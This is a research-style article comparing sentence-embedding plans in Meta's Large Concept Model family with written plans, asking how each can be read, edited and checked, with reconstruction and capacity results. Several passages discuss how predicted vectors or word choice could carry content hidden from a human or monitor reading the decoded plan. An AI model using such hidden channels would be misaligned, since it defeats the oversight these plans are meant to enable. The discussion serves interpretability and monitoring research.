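# Sentence-embedding plans and written plans: which can be read, edited and checked

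## What the two kinds of plan are and what inspecting them means

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Most language models have no separate step for deciding what a whole sentence or paragraph will be about. In some systems, the model first produces a plan, then generates the text with the plan as part of its input. A written plan consists of ordinary words, as an outline does. A vector plan consists of one or more sentence embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that each represent a whole sentence.

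A plan gives people a chance to see and correct what a model is about to write, but how easily they can do so depends on the plan's form. They can read a written outline directly. A vector plan is a long list of numbers, so in practice they read a sentence that another program generates from it. Whether that sentence accurately reflects the vector depends on how the system works.

### From tokens to sentence vectors

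Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, the program picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the input. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents an item so that similar items get similar numbers. An encoder network turns text into vectors, and a decoder network turns vectors back into text, one token at a time.

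Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria built SONAR, an encoder and decoder for whole sentences in 200 languages (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, *SONAR*, 2023). They started from the weights of an existing translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. In an ordinary translation model, the encoder outputs one vector per token, and the decoder can use all of them as it generates the translation. SONAR instead averages the token vectors into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, whatever the length of the sentence, and the decoder receives nothing else from the source.

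Three objectives shaped the space of vectors:

- **Translation.** The encoder takes a sentence in one language and the decoder has to produce it in another.
- **Denoising.** The encoder takes a corrupted sentence and the decoder has to restore the original.
- **Mean squared error.** The vectors of a sentence and of its translation should lie close together, and the objective penalises the squared distance between them.

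The total training loss is a weighted sum:

L = L(translation) + 0.1 · L(mean squared error) + 0.01 · L(denoising)

The small weight on denoising came out of trial runs. When Duquenne and colleagues added a plain copying objective to translation, the decoder learned to reproduce its input almost perfectly, but the space stopped being language-neutral. They measured this with a search test, in which a program has to find a sentence's English translation among decoys with an altered name, number or causal relation. The error rate was 19.6% with the translation objective alone, 65.7% with copying added, and 15.2% with the final mixture. So in SONAR they knowingly gave up some exactness of wording to get vectors that represent meaning across languages. That suits translation, but it suits a plan less well if the plan's reader cares about exact names and figures.

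In one example from their paper, the input is a long sentence in which Dr. Ehud Ur, a medical professor in Halifax, Nova Scotia, comments on some research. Encoding and decoding preserved the name, the university and the city, but changed "chair" to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned", and the research's early "days" to early "stages". This is a single example chosen by the authors, and other sentences fare much worse.

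After the main training, the encoder was frozen and the decoder was trained for longer, which improved the decoder's output without changing any vector. A vector therefore has no single fixed reading, because the sentence decoded from it depends partly on the decoder.

### How a Large Concept Model generates text

In *Large Concept Models* (December 2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta used SONAR to build a language model that predicts the vector of the next sentence instead of the next token. They called the vectors "concepts" and the network a Large Concept Model, or LCM.

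1. A segmenter splits the text into sentences, and breaks up any that run past 200 characters.
2. The SONAR encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
3. The LCM takes the vectors so far, x₁ to xₙ₋₁, and predicts the next one, x̂ₙ.
4. The SONAR decoder turns x̂ₙ into a sentence.

Training changes only the network in step 3, not the encoder or decoder. A document ends when the predicted vector comes close enough to the vector for the sentence "End of text."

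Step 4 is optional during generation. The LCM can feed x̂ₙ straight back into step 3 and go on to the next sentence without producing any words. The decoder can turn the finished sequence of vectors into text afterwards, in any of the 200 languages. A token model, by contrast, needs the words it has already generated as input to predict the next one.

In the LCM training data, where the average sentence had 27 tokens and 88 characters, storing the vectors took fifteen to twenty times as much space as storing the raw text. The LCM gains by taking fewer steps, one for an average sentence where a token model would take 27.

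The first version of the model learned by regression, which means that training minimised the squared distance ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖² between the predicted vector and the true one. Many different sentences can follow a given passage, and regression tends towards their average, which may not correspond to any sentence at all. The team therefore turned to diffusion, a method that image generators use. During training they mixed a true vector x⁰ with random noise ε,

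xᵗ = αₜx⁰ + σₜε,

where αₜ and σₜ set the proportions of signal and noise at step t. The network learned to recover x⁰ from the noisy mixture and the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up over some 40 steps, so that different starting noise can lead to different sentences and not to a blend of them. On generated short stories an automatic coherence score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for the regression model and 0.97 and 0.94 for two diffusion variants. An ordinary token model of about the same size got 0.98. The team then scaled up one of the diffusion variants to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 142 billion sentences.

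Each x̂ₙ is a very short-range vector plan that fixes the content of one sentence before any of its words exist. A plan in the everyday sense covers more than one sentence. Barrault and colleagues also tried a vector that stands for the topic of a whole coming paragraph, which they called a plan concept.

### The written alternative

A token model can plan in words with no change to its architecture. It generates the plan as text, then generates the document with the plan still in its input. Barrault and colleagues mention outlines and summaries of the text to come as the popular ways of doing this. Two other formats are well suited to checking. An entity list gives the names, dates and figures that the text should contain, usually in order, and a string search can show whether they appear. A question list gives the questions that the text has to answer, and a reader can check the finished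 text against them.

The instructions that the LCM team used to produce training plans include an example paragraph with a comic-book plot. In it, a city neighbourhood lies in ruins. Superman recognises the work of Voltar, an enemy he once barely defeated, and understands that it is a challenge. A plan for this paragraph might be a list of entities, such as "Superman; Voltar; a city neighbourhood", or a list of questions, such as "Who attacked the neighbourhood? How does Superman know? What does the attacker want?" The LCM team wanted a plan of one short sentence, which can exist either as written text or as a sentence embedding.

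| | Written plan | Vector plan |
|---|---|---|
| The plan itself | "An old enemy of Superman's, Voltar, appeared and challenged him." | (x₁, x₂, x₃, …, x₁₀₂₄), the SONAR vector of that sentence |
| Where the name "Voltar" is | In one word | In no particular number; the encoder spreads it over the vector |
| How a person finds out what the plan is | Reads it | Runs the decoder and reads the resulting sentence |
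| How a person swaps Voltar for another villain | Retypes one word | Decodes the vector, retypes the word and encodes the new sentence, or shifts the numbers directly |

The right-hand column has more steps, and content can change unintentionally at each one. How much it changes has to be measured by experiment. Written plans also have a weakness that the table leaves out, which is that the model may not follow them. For example, the model may not mention Voltar even if the outline includes "Voltar appeared".

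### The plan-concept experiment

Barrault and colleagues envisioned an LCM that would generate sentences until it predicted a "break concept", a vector that marks the end of a paragraph. A separate large planning model would then produce a plan for the next paragraph, and the LCM would continue with that plan as part of its input. They tested a simpler design, the Large Planning Concept Model (LPCM), in which a single model learned to predict ordinary sentences, breaks, and one plan concept for each paragraph.

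Ordinary documents do not come with plans, so the team used Llama-3.1-8B-IT, an open language model from Meta, to write them for training. They split the documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and asked Llama to describe each paragraph's topic in at most one sentence, using as few words as possible and without being generic. (For the Superman paragraph, "Superman" alone counted as a bad answer.) Llama wrote descriptions for about 320 million paragraphs containing 1.5 billion sentences, a little under five per paragraph. The LPCM learned to predict the SONAR vectors of these descriptions, which served as its plan concepts.

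For comparison, the team trained an ordinary diffusion LCM with the same number of parameters, on the same data and for the same number of steps, but with no breaks or plans in the sequence. They instruction-tuned both models and had them generate texts for prompts from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic educational texts and stories. They then removed the break and plan concepts so that the two sets of texts looked alike. Llama-3.1-8B-IT was again the judge, this time rating coherence from 0 to 5.

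The planning model scored 2.82 on average (standard deviation 0.62) and the baseline 2.74 (0.70). The difference was significant beyond the 99.9% level in a paired t-test, which compares the two models prompt by prompt, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it is small, at 0.08 points on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation.

The plans may not account for all of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B-IT both wrote the plans and judged the results, so it could favour texts that divide into the sort of topics it would have named itself. On a separate dataset, its agreement with human judges of coherence was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That beat the automatic metric the team had used before, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. The LPCM also had paragraph breaks as well as plans, while the baseline had neither, and the breaks alone may have helped. A third model with breaks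 and no plans would have separated the two effects.

For comparing written and vector plans, the more important gap is that the experiment had no arm with a written plan. Llama wrote every plan in the training data as a readable sentence before it was turned into a vector, so the team could have given the same sentences to a token model of the same size and compared the results. The experiment is weak evidence that planning helps an LCM stay coherent, but it doesn't show whether vectors or sentences make better plans. It also measured only the finished text, so we can't tell from the reported result whether a predicted plan concept decodes into a sensible topic description, or whether the paragraph that followed was on that topic.

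During training, each plan vector comes from a sentence that Llama wrote, so readers can check the decoder's output against that sentence. When the model is in use, the LPCM predicts the plan vector without a source sentence, and the decoder's output is the only text available.

### Models that came after

The LCM has had several successors, which differ in ways that matter for inspection. SONAR-LLM (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, August 2025) also predicts the SONAR vector of the next sentence, but its training runs each predicted vector through the frozen SONAR decoder and penalises the model when the decoder gives a low probability to the words of the true next sentence. The model therefore learns directly to produce vectors that decode well, which an LCM learns only indirectly. GPT-4o graded stories from models of several sizes, and at the largest size it graded, coherence was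 6.0 for SONAR-LLM, 2.9 for a diffusion LCM and 8.1 for a plain token model. These were small models of children's stories, with at most 900 million parameters, so the gaps may not carry over to larger ones.

Meta's later work has added more languages and more kinds of input. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, replaced the encoder with one that covers more than 4,200 language varieties and, unlike the original, was trained on code and mathematics. They also trained Spectrum, a language model that takes sequences of the new vectors as input. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, mapped images and video into the SONAR space and tuned an LCM to work with them, calling the result V-LCM. V-LCM still uses the original SONAR because its underlying LCM was trained in that space. Findings about the 2023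 encoder therefore apply directly to the LCM and V-LCM, but only by analogy to anything that uses the newer encoder.

Another group of models also predicts "concepts", but these concepts are not sentences. ConceptLM, introduced in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), predicts concepts from a vocabulary that it learns. In September 2026 the Intern-NCP Team (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, scaled the idea up to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. Their network averages its internal states over a fixed number of consecutive tokens and matches the average against learned codebooks, which are finite sets of reference vectors. It then predicts the next such concept and adds the prediction to the token-level states that it uses to predict the next word. The model reached the final training loss of a comparable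 token model, OLMo-3-7B, after 51.3% of the training tokens.

That is a considerable gain in efficiency, but these concepts are not vector plans in the sense that matters here. Each covers a fixed stretch of tokens that may begin or end mid-sentence. The decoder uses the concept and the token states together, and no part of the network is designed to turn a concept alone into words. An LCM, by contrast, has a decoder built to turn its vectors into sentences.

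### Reading, editing and verifying

"Inspectability" here means how well people or software can read a plan, edit it with predictable effect, and check it. A plan can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Reading tests whether someone with access to the plan can correctly state what it contains. The errors to count are omissions, additions and substitutions. The reader is the only source of error with a written plan, but a vector plan has to be decoded into a sentence first, and the decoder can leave out something the vector holds or add something it doesn't. Duquenne and colleagues acknowledge in their own evaluations that a decoder, being a language model, can add plausible words that were never in the vector.

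Editing tests whether a change to the plan produces the intended change in the text. This requires measuring both whether the requested change appeared and whether anything else changed. For example, replacing Voltar with another villain in the plan should change the villain in the text without turning the challenge into a truce.

Verifying means testing whether a stated property holds, for instance that the plan names no private individual or that the finished text followed the plan. The answer is yes or no, so evaluators can count false alarms and misses. It is also the easiest test to automate. A monitor can search a written plan for a name, and it can check a vector plan with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property directly from the numbers.

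Reading, editing and checking should be scored separately, because a plan can do well on one and badly on another. A probe may reliably detect that a vector concerns a named person while nobody can tell what the vector has to do with that person, so the plan can be checked but not read. Everyone may understand a written outline, yet editing it achieves nothing if the model ignores it.

Barrault and colleagues claim that the LCM's explicit hierarchical structure makes long-form output more readable for people and makes it easier for users to make local, interactive edits. The paper has no study of readers and no editing experiment, so both claims still need to be tested.

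The readability claim is about the output, not the plan, and a text can be pleasant to read even if the vectors behind it are opaque. The paper's closest measure of readability is a classifier's estimate of how acceptable each generated sentence is as English, and it does not favour the LCM. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the LCM scored 0.77 and three instruction-tuned token models scored 0.96 to 0.97. The paper notes that human-written summaries also scored below the token models, at 0.85, and suggests that such classifiers may be biased towards machine text. That explanation fits this dataset but not XSum, another set of news summaries, where the human-written ones scored highest at 0.99, the token models ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and the LCM scored lowest at 0.68. However, the fluency of single sentences is a poor proxy for the readability of a long, well-organised document,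 which is what the claim is about.

The editing claim has a plausible mechanism, since each sentence has its own vector and a user could replace one while leaving the rest alone. But the LCM predicts each vector from the ones before it, so the later vectors may no longer fit after an edit. If the model predicts them again, the edit is no longer local. The same problem arises when someone changes a sentence in the middle of a token model's text, so an advantage for the LCM would have to come from something else, such as editing a plan concept that the rest of the paragraph then follows.

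## Theoretical arguments: what a vector can hold and what decoding can show

A sentence decoded from a vector plan can omit part of the plan for two reasons. The vector may lack the content, either because 1,024 numbers cannot hold that much or because the encoder dropped it. Or the vector may hold the content but the decoder leaves it out. We can calculate fairly well whether 1,024 numbers are enough, but it is harder to rule out an omission by the decoder. How much such an omission matters depends on whether the model receives the sentence or the vector at its next step.

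### The capacity sum

Computers commonly store each of a SONAR vector's 1,024 numbers in 32 bits, so one vector takes up 32,768 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the preceding text. At the upper estimate, a sentence at the LCM segmenter's limit of 200 characters carries 200 × 1.3 = 260 bits, less than a hundredth of the vector's size.

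Shannon's figure is an average over ordinary prose, and names, dates and numbers are harder to predict than the average letter. But a vector has plenty of room even under harsher assumptions. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that one token carries only 15 to 18 bits, because current vocabularies have between about 32,000 and 256,000 entries. Listing the token numbers of a 20-token sentence would therefore take at most 360 bits.

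| | Bits |
|---|---|
| A SONAR vector at 32 bits per number | 32,768 |
| 200 random characters (26 letters and the space) | 951 |
| A quantized SONAR vector | 832 |
| 20 tokens as a bare list, 18 bits each | 360 |
| 200 characters of ordinary English, at 1.3 bits each | 260 |

To build a version of the LCM that predicts discrete units, Barrault and colleagues quantized SONAR vectors with a series of codebooks. The program finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the sentence's vector, subtracts it, finds the entry in the second codebook nearest to the remainder, and continues through 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, each choice takes 13 bits and the whole sentence takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits. The sum of the 64 chosen entries replaces the original vector.

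The team scored the result with AutoBLEU, which measures the word overlap between a sentence and its decoded version. The score rose as they added codebooks and reached about 70% of the score for unquantized vectors. So quantizing to 832 bits, more than three times Shannon's upper estimate for a long sentence, still lost a good deal of wording. But the codebooks minimise distance between vectors, and two sentences with different names can have vectors that are close together. The decoder also caused some of the loss. When the team retrained it on 1.2 million quantized sentences, the score rose without any more bits.

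### Room and noise

The figure of 32,768 bits assumes that every bit of every number carries information, which cannot be true of a vector that a model predicts, because predictions contain errors. A standard result is that a number with signal variance S and noise variance N carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. If the prediction error is as large as the signal (N = S), each number carries at most half a bit and 1,024 of them carry at most 512, still about twice what a long English sentence needs. This calculation assumes that the numbers vary independently and that the encoder uses them perfectly, and neither is true of SONAR. It still suggests that a better encoder of the same size could tolerate a lot of error.

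Shao and colleagues faced this trade-off between compactness and error tolerance when they built a model that predicts one vector for every four tokens. Their first encoder packed four tokens into ten numbers, and its decoder recovered over 99.9% of tokens. But they found it practically impossible to train a language model in that space, because a tiny error in a vector could make the decoder produce unrelated text. They then used 128 numbers for the same four tokens and added random noise during training, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 on each number. The decoder still recovered over 99.9% of tokens, and the language model worked. A plan that a model has to predict therefore needs more numbers than decoding alone requires. SONAR has some to spare, with about 51 numbers per token for a 20-token sentence, compared with 32 in the second design and 2.5 in the first.

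Other results also suggest that vector size isn't the cause of errors. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) adjusted a single input vector to a frozen language model until the model reproduced a given passage from it. Llama 3.1 8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced all 20 test passages of 1,000 characters. Llama 3.2 1B, with 2,048 numbers, reproduced one. The larger model had both a longer vector and more knowledge of English for filling in predictable words, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Each vector also took hundreds of optimisation steps to find, whereas an encoder has to produce its vector in one pass. Sastre and Rosá cite a one-pass system that recovered much less from a single vector. They could not use their own vectors for anything except reproducing the passage, so a vector can store a text perfectly and still be useless as a plan.

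Even a short sentence stored in a large vector can be decoded incorrectly. *SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained sentence encoders and decoders of several sizes and tested them on "One two three four five six seven eight nine ten". The largest, with 2,048 numbers for twelve tokens, returned the sentence with "eight" before "seven". An and colleagues suspect that their method of marking word positions caused the error. A larger vector might not help, because the encoder adds all the token vectors together and so keeps word order only as well as those marks record it.

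The clearest evidence for SONAR itself comes from a test in which a model has to find a number in a long document and reproduce it exactly. Dragunov and colleagues fine-tuned SONAR-LLM for this task twice, once with the SONAR decoder frozen and once with it trainable. Accuracy was 21.6% with the frozen decoder and 41% with the trainable one. The encoder stayed frozen both times, and the document reached the model only as SONAR vectors, so those vectors must have held the exact number in a large share of the cases that the first version got wrong. The test can't show whether the encoder, the predicting network or the decoder caused the failures in the other 59% of cases. Retraining the decoder brought no significant gain on summarization, which suggests that the loss of information mainly affects exact symbols.

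The more likely causes of lost detail in SONAR plans are the training objective, which favoured meaning over wording, and decoders that recover only part of what a vector holds. Lack of room in the vector does not explain the loss.

### Many vectors, one sentence

A decoder that always picks its most probable output assigns one sentence to each vector, but many vectors can share the same sentence. A vector's bits have 2^32,768 possible settings, and there are only about 2^951 strings of 200 letters and spaces, so on average an enormous number of settings must share each string. But most of those settings are far from any vector that an encoder or a model would produce, so the count alone proves little about what happens in practice.

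The design of a useful decoder is a better argument. Shao and colleagues trained their decoder to tolerate noise, so it returns the same four tokens when noise shifts every number in the vector. A whole region of vectors therefore decodes to one text. SONAR's training has a similar effect, because it pulls a sentence and its translation towards the same point, and the user chooses the output language separately. A trace of the source language can remain in a vector without affecting the decoded words. In one editing test, shifting a vector from English towards Spanish left the decoded text unchanged.

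Write D for decoding, E for encoding and x̂ for a predicted vector. Anyone who has the decoded sentence D(x̂) can encode it again and get E(D(x̂)). The original vector is then

x̂ = E(D(x̂)) + r,

where r is whatever the sentence does not account for. Barrault and colleagues expect r to differ from zero, since an LCM can predict a vector unlike that of any real sentence and the decoder may then move it to the nearest plausible one. They measure the effect with a round-trip distance. If the LCM feeds x̂ into its next step, that step receives r as well, and the person reading the sentence does not.

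This hardly matters for the sentence being decoded, because that sentence is the output itself and a reader has nothing more to find out about it. The problem is with later sentences. Two vectors could both decode to "An old enemy of Superman's, Voltar, appeared and challenged him" and still lead the model to different next sentences, one describing a fight and the other a truce.

Whether r contains anything useful depends on training. An LCM trains on documents whose context vectors all come from real sentences, and its loss penalises any distance between the predicted vector and the true one. This does not reward extra content in r, so in a standard LCM r is probably just error, although the network may still react to it. SONAR-LLM constrains its vectors less, because its loss depends only on the probabilities of the decoded words, and two vectors that give the same probabilities have the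 same loss. The risk of hidden content in r would be greater in a model that passed raw vectors from step to step and was trained on the quality of its finished answers, because training would reinforce any content in r that improved the answers, whether or not the decoder turned it into words.

### Passing on the vector or passing on the text

A designer can remove r by decoding each predicted vector, encoding the resulting sentence, and giving the model only the new vector. The next input is then E(D(x̂)), which anyone with the encoder can compute from the text. SentenceVAE has to work this way because its language model takes only sentence-encoder outputs as input, and Barrault and colleagues note that the vectors it predicts belong to a different space. Each sentence must therefore become text before it can re-enter the context. An LCM's inputs and predictions share one space, so it can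 skip this step, but an operator can still add it.

In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to solve problems by predicting one vector per reasoning step. "Reconstruction" vectors were trained to reproduce a given step, and "contextual" vectors to produce the next step from the question and the steps so far. A third kind was contextual but also had to resemble the reconstruction vector of the same step. They ran the same trained models with each step decoded and re-encoded, and again with each vector passed on unchanged. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first method, then the second.

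| | Logic (ProsQA) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Planning (Blocksworld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual, tied to one sentence | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Reasoning written as ordinary text | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |

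Accuracy does not drop consistently when the program discards r, which suggests that r carries little that the models need. Most of the differences are a point or two in either direction, which may be chance on models this small. The largest is in arithmetic with reconstruction vectors, where accuracy was 9.3 points higher after re-encoding. This fits the view of Hwang and colleagues that re-encoding keeps errors from accumulating. The main loss was in planning, where accuracy fell 4.5 points with the vectors tied to one sentence. These results come from small models that trained on true vectors at every step, so they are weak evidence about a large model trained on its final answers.

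Re-encoding also takes more computation than passing the vector on. On the planning problems, ordinary written reasoning took about 59 billion arithmetic operations per problem, re-encoding took 52 billion and passing the vector on took 29 billion. On these problems, sending every step through text removes most of the saving in computation that motivates vector models.

Re-encoding the decoded text limits what passes to the next step to information in that text, but some of it may be lost. For example, if the decoded sentence names Voltar but the encoder does not preserve the exact name, the model receives something closer to "a villain". An inspector who reads "Voltar" might then wrongly conclude that the model is using a detail it never received.

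Quantization could give a complete record without any decoding. If a model passed on only the sum of the codebook entries it had chosen, 64 whole numbers would record exactly what each sentence contributed to the context, although nobody could read them directly. The LCM variant that predicted such entries one at a time scored 0.70 for coherence on generated stories, well below both diffusion models. Barrault and colleagues suggest that SONAR quantizes badly because it was not trained for that. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* also uses codebooks, on the grounds that plain regression lets a model output arbitrary vectors with no definition of a valid one. But its network passes on a weighted average of the entries instead of choosing one. This restricts the possible vectors but still leaves infinitely many, so a list of entry numbers would not be a full record.

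### When a written plan is the whole plan

A person can read a written plan token by token, exactly as the model receives it, but the model may use more than those tokens. As a token model processes its input, it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer, and later tokens draw on these vectors through a mechanism called attention. When a model writes an outline and then a story, the story can therefore depend on the hidden states of the outline, the prompt and anything else that came before.

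The network computes these hidden states from the visible text and its fixed weights, so they contain no information from outside that text, and anyone with the weights could compute them again. But they can contain conclusions that the text does not state. For example, the hidden states computed from the prompt might in effect determine that Voltar will turn out to be Superman's brother. The outline might mention only a challenge, and the brother could then appear in the story without having been in the plan.

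The written plan is the only channel if the finished text depends on the earlier context solely through the plan. With C for the context, P for the plan and Y for the finished text, the condition is

p(Y | P, C) = p(Y | P).

The usual arrangement breaks this condition because C stays in the model's input while the model writes. An operator can enforce the condition by giving the plan to a fresh copy of the model that has never received C, but the plan then has to grow to include everything the story needs. For example, a fresh copy that receives only "An old enemy of Superman's, Voltar, appeared and challenged him" has no information about the ruined neighbourhood.

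Even then the plan does not determine the whole story. The fresh copy has the same weights as the planner and will tend to fill gaps the way the planner would have, so if the model tends to write about long-lost brothers, both may add one that the plan doesn't mention. The planner could also convey information through its choice of words that a reader would not notice. But a 20-token plan carries at most about 360 bits, and the operator has a copy of all of them.

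A plan concept in an LCM fails the same test, because the model predicts each sentence from both the plan concept and the vectors of all the earlier sentences. For text to hold the whole state, an operator would have to re-encode every earlier vector as well as the plan.

### Models with vectors and token links

Some models use sentence or concept vectors but keep ordinary connections between tokens. Barrault and colleagues mention earlier systems for summarization and general text that predicted the next sentence's embedding while keeping token-level links across sentences. NCP-ArchPreview, a recent and much larger example, adds its predicted concepts to the token states and has connections that run directly from the early token layers to the late ones. Even a perfect reading of the concept would miss the information carried by the token-level and direct connections.

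*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes a model that writes each sentence token by token, then compresses it into one vector and discards the tokens. When writing the next sentence, the model can use the vectors of up to 40 earlier ones. It has no decoder to reconstruct a sentence from its vector and no training objective that rewards reconstruction. Training shapes the vectors only by passing the prediction error on later sentences back through them.

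After 50 million training tokens, this model reached a perplexity of 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a matched GPT-2 (lower perplexity means better prediction of the next token). The advantage depended on that backward flow, so the vectors appear to store what will be useful later, much as a plan does. A reader can see every sentence the model writes but cannot directly tell what information it kept from each. Re-encoding the text would reproduce the vectors exactly but would not make them readable.

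### The best case for each form

The best theoretical argument for vector plans is that they put the relevant information in one known place for a monitor to check, whereas a token model might spread the same decision over many layers and positions. The SONAR decoder receives only a single vector of 1,024 numbers, so everything that shapes the words of the next sentence passes through that vector. The argument assumes that the decoder or a probe can pick up everything in the vector that affects the later text.

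Hwang and colleagues found a case where that assumption looks doubtful. On the logic problems, contextual vectors did about eleven points worse when training tied each one to a single sentence. They attribute this to the problems rewarding keeping track of several possibilities at once, which a single sentence per step makes harder. If that is right, the vectors were useful there because they held more than a single sentence could express, and a decoded sentence would show the reader only one of the possibilities.

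The best argument for written plans is that the reader and the model work from the same tokens, so nothing is lost between them and any edit to the plan changes the model's input. This assumes that the model does not rely on hidden states that go beyond the plan. An operator can ensure this by giving the plan to a fresh copy of the model, which works with existing models and needs no new training. The equivalent for vectors is to re-encode every step from its text. This is also practical, but the model then uses the encoder's output instead of the text, so it may lack a name or figure that the reader can see.

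## Reconstruction tests: what survives encoding and decoding

Researchers can test how much a sentence embedding preserves by encoding a sentence, decoding the vector and comparing the result with the original. Differences can come from the encoder or the decoder, and the test doesn't show which. This is the easiest case for a vector plan because the vector comes from a real sentence. A vector predicted by a model also contains prediction error, so reconstruction scores are closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy readers should expect from predicted plans.

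### What AutoBLEU counts

AutoBLEU applies BLEU, a score from machine translation, to a sentence and its decoded version:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the decoded sentence that also occur in the original. The penalty BP lowers the score when the decoded sentence is shorter than the original, and otherwise equals 1. A perfect copy scores 100.

This constructed 16-word sentence contains a date, a name and an amount: "On 14 March 2019 Ilse Brandt bought the old mill by the river for 4,250 euros." The table gives BLEU scores, ignoring capitals and punctuation, for five possible decodings.

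| Decoded sentence | What changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| On 14 March 2019 Ilse Brandt bought the old mill by the river for 4,250 euros. | Nothing | 100 |
| On 14 March 2019 Ilse Brandt bought the old mill by the river for 4,750 euros. | The amount is wrong | 88 |
| On 14 March 2019 Ilse Brandt purchased the old mill by the river for 4,250 euros. | One harmless synonym | 82 |
| On 15 March 2019 Ilse Brandl bought the old mill by the river for 4,750 euros. | Date, surname and amount are wrong | 55 |
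| Ilse Brandt purchased the old riverside mill on 14 March 2019 for 4,250 euros. | Only the wording | 28 |

A sentence that gets all three facts wrong scores twice as high as a correct paraphrase, because BLEU gives every word the same weight and a change in word order breaks many word sequences. The wrong amount lowers the score less than the synonym only because the amount is near the end of the sentence, where fewer sequences contain it.

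The bias against paraphrase matters for SONAR because SONAR paraphrases a lot. Duquenne and colleagues extended the encoder to speech, decoded the speech vectors into transcripts, and compared them with transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In Spanish, SONAR scored 58.9 on BLEU, against 85.3 for the later of two Whisper versions. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, the scores were closer, at 0.936 and 0.979. Duquenne and colleagues attributed the difference to paraphrasing.

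BERTScore penalizes synonyms less, but it can still give a high score to text with the wrong amount. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used it in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* to score text recovered from embeddings, and they warn that it does not measure whether names or numbers survived. For a plan, counting the names, dates and amounts that come back unchanged would be more useful. Most published results use overall scores instead, which measure wording and general meaning more than facts.

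### SONAR on real sentences

Barrault and colleagues measured AutoBLEU with the original SONAR decoder and with an English decoder that they had retrained on a sample of the LCM's training data. During retraining, they added random noise to the vectors so that the decoder would cope better with imperfect predictions. They used 10,000 random sentences from each corpus, except for Flores, a translation benchmark, where they used the whole development set.

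| Corpus | Original decoder | Retrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flores (translation benchmark) | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN and Daily Mail (news) | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.7 | 87.5 |

Both decoders received the same vectors, so the gains of 8.5 to 15.1 points come from content already in the vectors that the original decoder failed to use. The remaining 12 to 14 points could come from the encoder or the second decoder, and much of that may be harmless rewording. The gains are largest on books, where the original decoder did worst. After retraining, the four corpora are within 2.4 points of each other, which suggests that the original decoder also caused much of the earlier difference between kinds of text.

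These scores are for English. When Duquenne and colleagues averaged across 200 languages, the original SONAR scored 32.4, and 41.7 after they trained its decoder for longer. The version with a plain copying objective, which they rejected because it damaged the alignment between languages, scored 94.6. A person who reads decoded plans in a less common language should therefore expect considerably more rewording than in English, and possibly more errors.

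### Sentence length

Long sentences are harder to reconstruct from a single vector. Barrault and colleagues split 10,000 documents, about 500,000 sentences, with two tools: SpaCy, which relies on rules, and SaT ("Segment any Text"), which predicts where sentences end. They ran each tool with and without a limit on sentence length, then encoded and decoded every segment. Without a limit, reconstruction was markedly worse for both tools, especially on sentences of more than 250 characters. With a limit of 200 characters, SaT scored slightly but consistently higher than SpaCy, so they used it to prepare the LCM's training data.

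The same paper also reports that AutoBLEU drops by only 1–2% for long sentences and drops more when noise is added to the vector. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, but it comes from 50 million random text fragments, which may have contained fewer of the badly split sentences that hurt the uncapped tools. Either way, the limit affects anyone reading a plan, because a 300-character sentence becomes two vectors, and a buyer's name may end up in one and the price in the other.

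Li (2026), in *ReconSpan*, gave SONAR a much stricter test. He cut fixed-length windows from 500 Wikipedia documents, encoded and decoded each one with SONAR, and counted how many it reproduced exactly. He did the same with his own encoder and decoder, which also use vectors of 1,024 numbers but which he trained only to reproduce text.

| Window length in tokens | SONAR: BLEU | SONAR: exact copies | Li's model: BLEU | Li's model: exact copies |
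|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 14.6% | 88 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 72 | 6.6% | 84 | 45.2% |
| 32 | 67 | 0.8% | 56 | 2.2% |
| 64 | 45 | 0% | 28 | 0% |
| 128 | 17 | 0% | 16 | 0% |

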